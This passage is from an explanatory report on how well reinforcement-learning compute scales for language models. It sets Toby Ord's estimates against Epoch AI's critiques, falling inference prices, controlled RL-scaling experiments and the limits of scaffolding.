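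One reason for caution, according to the reply, is that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, however well a developer trains them. Another is that small models that imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work.

Epoch has since measured the trend more systematically and found a faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In their most striking case, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an o3 model in January 2025 and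 $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computation used for each answer falls more slowly than its price. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented that AI companies make losses, so investors may be subsidising some of the low prices.

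If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would cancel a 30-fold increase in cost in about 16 months. At fivefold a year, this would take a little over two years. This is a good answer to Ord for users whose task stays the same, but a weaker one for users who move to the newest model each time it can do something harder, because they keep paying the launch price. Ord and Epoch can both be right, since Ord describes the cost of the best available capability and Epoch describes the cost of a fixed one.

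Cheaper inference should make RL cheaper, since much of the work in RL is generating attempts. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. If RL benefits to a similar degree, the number of attempts companies can generate will grow faster than their raw computing power.

The prices businesses actually paid per token fell more slowly than the benchmark prices. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Part of the drop probably came from businesses switching to weaker models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The price per token also leaves out how many tokens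 each task takes, which longer reasoning increases.

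## How much capability additional RL compute buys

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer the questions. Ord's argument that RL scales poorly starts from the difference between the two charts' slopes.

### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

Each chart covers a factor of about 100 in compute, on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI originally left the numbers off, but Ord reproduced a version with relative amounts in a November 2025 revision of his essay, which confirms the range. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

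Inference therefore added 30 points per order of magnitude of compute, and RL added 16.5. To add the same 60 points, RL needs 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord treated the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, which gives four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. The difference between these estimates is within the error of reading the charts. Under Ord's approximation, the increase in RL compute must be the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain, so 10 times as much RL compute helps about as much as 3 times as much inference compute.

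The inference slope seems fairly typical. Ord found nearly the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He noted that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

Ord checked the RL slope in two ways. On OpenAI's chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude. This is close to the first estimate, though both come from the same company and use versions of the same exam. The second check uses answer length. If o3 had 10 times o1's RL compute, it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and on OpenAI's chart it did. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. This would fit the slope if GPT-5 had 10 times o3's RL compute,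 but OpenAI has not published that figure, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the slope.

Other companies mostly keep such curves confidential. Ord argued that their RL probably doesn't scale notably better than OpenAI's, because their models are about as good. This is weak evidence, because two companies can reach similar scores with different mixtures of pre-training and RL.

The RL chart may also overstate the gains from RL. DeepSeek's model wrote longer answers as training went on, and if o1 did the same, some of its 33 points came from extra inference.

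### From RL compute to pre-training compute

Ord then asked how much RL compute would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He had no direct comparison, so he used inference compute as an intermediate step. Andy Jones in 2021, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023, had estimated that 100 times as much training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute, which is three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so the jump would take six, or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

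This step is much less certain than the first. Jones studied board games, and both estimates predate reasoning models, so they may not apply to long chains of reasoning. Small errors in the exponent also change the result a lot. With the unrounded slope of 16.5 points, the estimate falls from a million to about 280,000. Ord called the conversion an educated guess, but his conclusion that RL can't deliver even one more GPT-sized jump depends on it.

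Ord thought the result fitted an argument he had made a month earlier, in the essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative republished. The argument concerns how much information a model gets from training, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pre-training. Once it can predict most of the text, the next token is less surprising and carries about 3 bits.

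In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Ord guessed that the hardest tasks in use in 2025 took about a million tokens each, which makes the difference a factor of about 3 million.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, one pass-or-fail attempt gives −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information on average. The maximum is one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.81 bits when a quarter of attempts succeed and about 0.12 bits when one in 64 does. A single attempt therefore gives the least information on the difficult tasks that companies want for RL.

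Ord listed several reasons to give the argument less weight. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than that from pre-training text. A reward for partial success can carry more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

### A constant handicap doesn't change the slope

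A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that RL being less efficient than pre-training doesn't by itself explain a shallower slope. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift four orders of magnitude to the right but be just as steep. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Ord agreed that his explanation didn't have the right shape, and suggested that longer attempts might be part of what was missing. In DeepSeek's run, the average length of an attempt grew roughly linearly, from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps,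 this halves the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute.

Halving the slope squares the factor of compute needed, whereas Ord's conversion cubes it, since 100³ is 1,000,000. The reader guessed that the true power was between 1.5 and 2, and could be lower still if developers kept attempts at a fixed length or found better training tasks. The table shows what each power would mean for a company that starts with equal amounts of RL and pre-training compute. The last column assumes that the company's total training compute grows three- to fourfold a year, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending recently has.

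| Way of getting the gain | Increase required | Growth in total training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 times | 50 times | 3 to 3.5 years |
| RL, power of 1.5 | 1,000 times | 500 times | 4.5 to 6 years |
| RL, power of 2 | 10,000 times | 5,000 times | 6 to 8 years |
| RL, power of 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 9.5 to 12 years |

Under the reader's range, the increase is very expensive rather than impossible. That range is no better supported than Ord's figure, though, and even at a power of 1.5, RL still costs more than pre-training for any skill that both can teach.

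### What controlled experiments found

OpenAI's charts compare finished products about which outsiders know little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead trained models themselves, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They trained on competition-style maths problems, kept 1,000 problems back, and measured how often the model solved those as RL compute, C, increased. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

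pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. When B is 2, reaching 90% of the total gain takes 9 times as much compute as reaching 10%. Khatri and colleagues fitted roughly this value to their preferred recipe, ScaleRL. When they went back to an older rule for turning rewards into weight changes, B fell to 1.77, at which reaching 90% of the gain would take 12 times as much compute as reaching 10%.

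Some choices mainly changed how fast the model learned. Reorganizing the work so that chips spent less time idle, for example, got the model to nearly the same ceiling sooner. Other choices changed the ceiling, A, which rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when an early version of the recipe calculated the model's final probabilities with more precision. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one. With a stable recipe, however, the early part of a run predicted the rest well. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

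Epoch AI used these experiments to question the figure of 10,000. In one comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Suppose OpenAI has since doubled its slope from 16.5 points per order of magnitude to 33. A gain of 60 points would then take about 66 times as much RL compute, and RL would scale slightly better than inference does on the o1 charts. Epoch considered large improvements likely because RL had cost OpenAI so little at the time of o1 and o3 that the company had no pressure to use it efficiently.

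The comparison shows that the slope depends on the method, so Ord's number can't apply to all RL, but it leaves OpenAI's slope unknown. Epoch acknowledged that the experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 and o3, and most of the runs that compared methods took 16,000 GPU-hours or less. Extra compute in these experiments also meant more passes over the same 50,000 or so problems, and the test problems came from the same collection. Performance that climbs steeply towards a ceiling under those conditions may not keep doing so across four orders of magnitude of compute and many kinds of task.

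Some of Khatri and colleagues' results even favour Ord. When they raised the output limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling, so the extra capability came with longer answers. Starting from a larger pre-trained model also raised the ceiling. The much larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

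A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves predict performance on other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems for 200 steps, and a second copy on maths and code. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the maths-and-code model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both fits were reliable for maths but less reliable for coding and planning.

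Extending the trend from o1 and o3 is risky because a straight line on a chart gives little indication of how soon it will bend. Ord's slope may overstate the gains from further RL of the same kind. It may also understate future progress, since new tasks or methods could start another curve with a higher ceiling.

### Whether the gains are narrower

Ord's best guess at how RL succeeds despite providing little information was that it teaches a few skills deeply and doesn't generalise much beyond them. DeepMind's Go program was far better than any human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers nearly every subject people have written about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers had neither planned nor noticed. Ord expected fewer of these unplanned abilities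 as companies shift towards RL.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support. Training on maths problems always improved maths. On many other tasks, RL on the same problems improved either a Qwen model or a Google Gemma model and made the other worse. Adding code problems improved the Qwen model's performance on coding but not on every other task.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions did more damage, however, making the Gemma model worse on every subject outside maths. The narrowness of the training material may therefore matter as much as RL itself. Companies now train on a much wider range of tasks than maths and code, and these experiments can't show how far the resulting skills spread.

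### Whether inference or scaffolding can replace RL

The claim that 100 times as much inference is worth 10,000 times as much RL raises the question of whether a company could skip the RL. Another reader asked Ord if xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version think for 100 times as long. The reader thought that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so an older model would level off too early.

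Ord replied that he had never meant RL was dispensable, since a model needs it to make good use of the longer reasoning that brings most of the gain. He also conceded that one line of his essay was stronger than he intended. That line suggested that the industry may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, where the November version of the essay has "may be losing".

Epoch AI agreed that more inference often seems more efficient than more RL when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. But RL has also made tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks on which the research organisation METR tests AI agents. Ord's exchange rate therefore applies to models that have already learned to reason, on tasks partly within their reach, and can't be used to estimate the compute needed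 for a task that a model can't do at all.

Cheng and colleagues measured something close to the reader's question by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. On BoxNet, a type of reasoning puzzle, the results for the Qwen model were:

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.8% | 34.0% |
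| After RL on maths | 9.9% | 51.0% |

The untrained model solved far more puzzles with 1,024 attempts than the trained one did with one, but it fell 17 points behind when both had 1,024. In maths, RL more often improved the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. RL seems to have made the model rely more on approaches that usually work and drop others that occasionally did. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 answers from the untrained one, though 16 answers are too few to show that the approach was new.

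A scaffold can exploit a model's occasional successes only if it can identify them. LATS could identify them on short programming problems because it ran each program on tests. For a question with no quick check, 1,024 attempts mostly produce wrong answers, and the few right ones are hard to find. If the model never succeeds, a scaffold has to make the task easier by splitting it up or adding tools, which works better on some tasks than others.

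Scaffolding may become more useful as reasoning gets longer. Ord noted that GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens in context, after which it has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. He guessed that extra thinking helps less beyond that point, and that dividing the work among many copies of the model could then compete with one very long chain of thought. The advantage might be small, because the copies would also have to exchange compressed summaries. Outsiders have a harder time catching up through scaffolding alone because they can only prompt the copies to cooperate, while a developer can train them to by running RL with the scaffold in place.

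### What progress since October 2025 can show

Both Ord and his critics predicted continued progress in 2026, so the improvement in models since his essay doesn't refute it. Ord had allowed for another one or two tenfold increases in RL compute, and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He also thought scores on tests that ignore cost might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference.

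Better scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from RL. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with roughly a ninth of the tokens. If Ord's exchange rate held and RL were the only cause, OpenAI would have had to increase RL compute about 75-fold. It may have done so, but it may also have found better RL methods or tasks, or started from a stronger pre-trained model. The higher price of GPT-5.2's tokens is consistent with a larger pre-trained model.

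Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. RL was evidently still working, but training scores don't show how much the model improved on other tasks. Ord has argued that the gap between measured gains and gains on other tasks is wider than it used to be, because companies apply RL to skills that they can check automatically and care enough about to train heavily, and benchmarks often measure those same skills.

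To separate the causes, a company would have to save copies of one pre-trained model at several stages of RL and test each at several answer lengths. Leading companies can run that test on their own models, but they generally treat such data as confidential.
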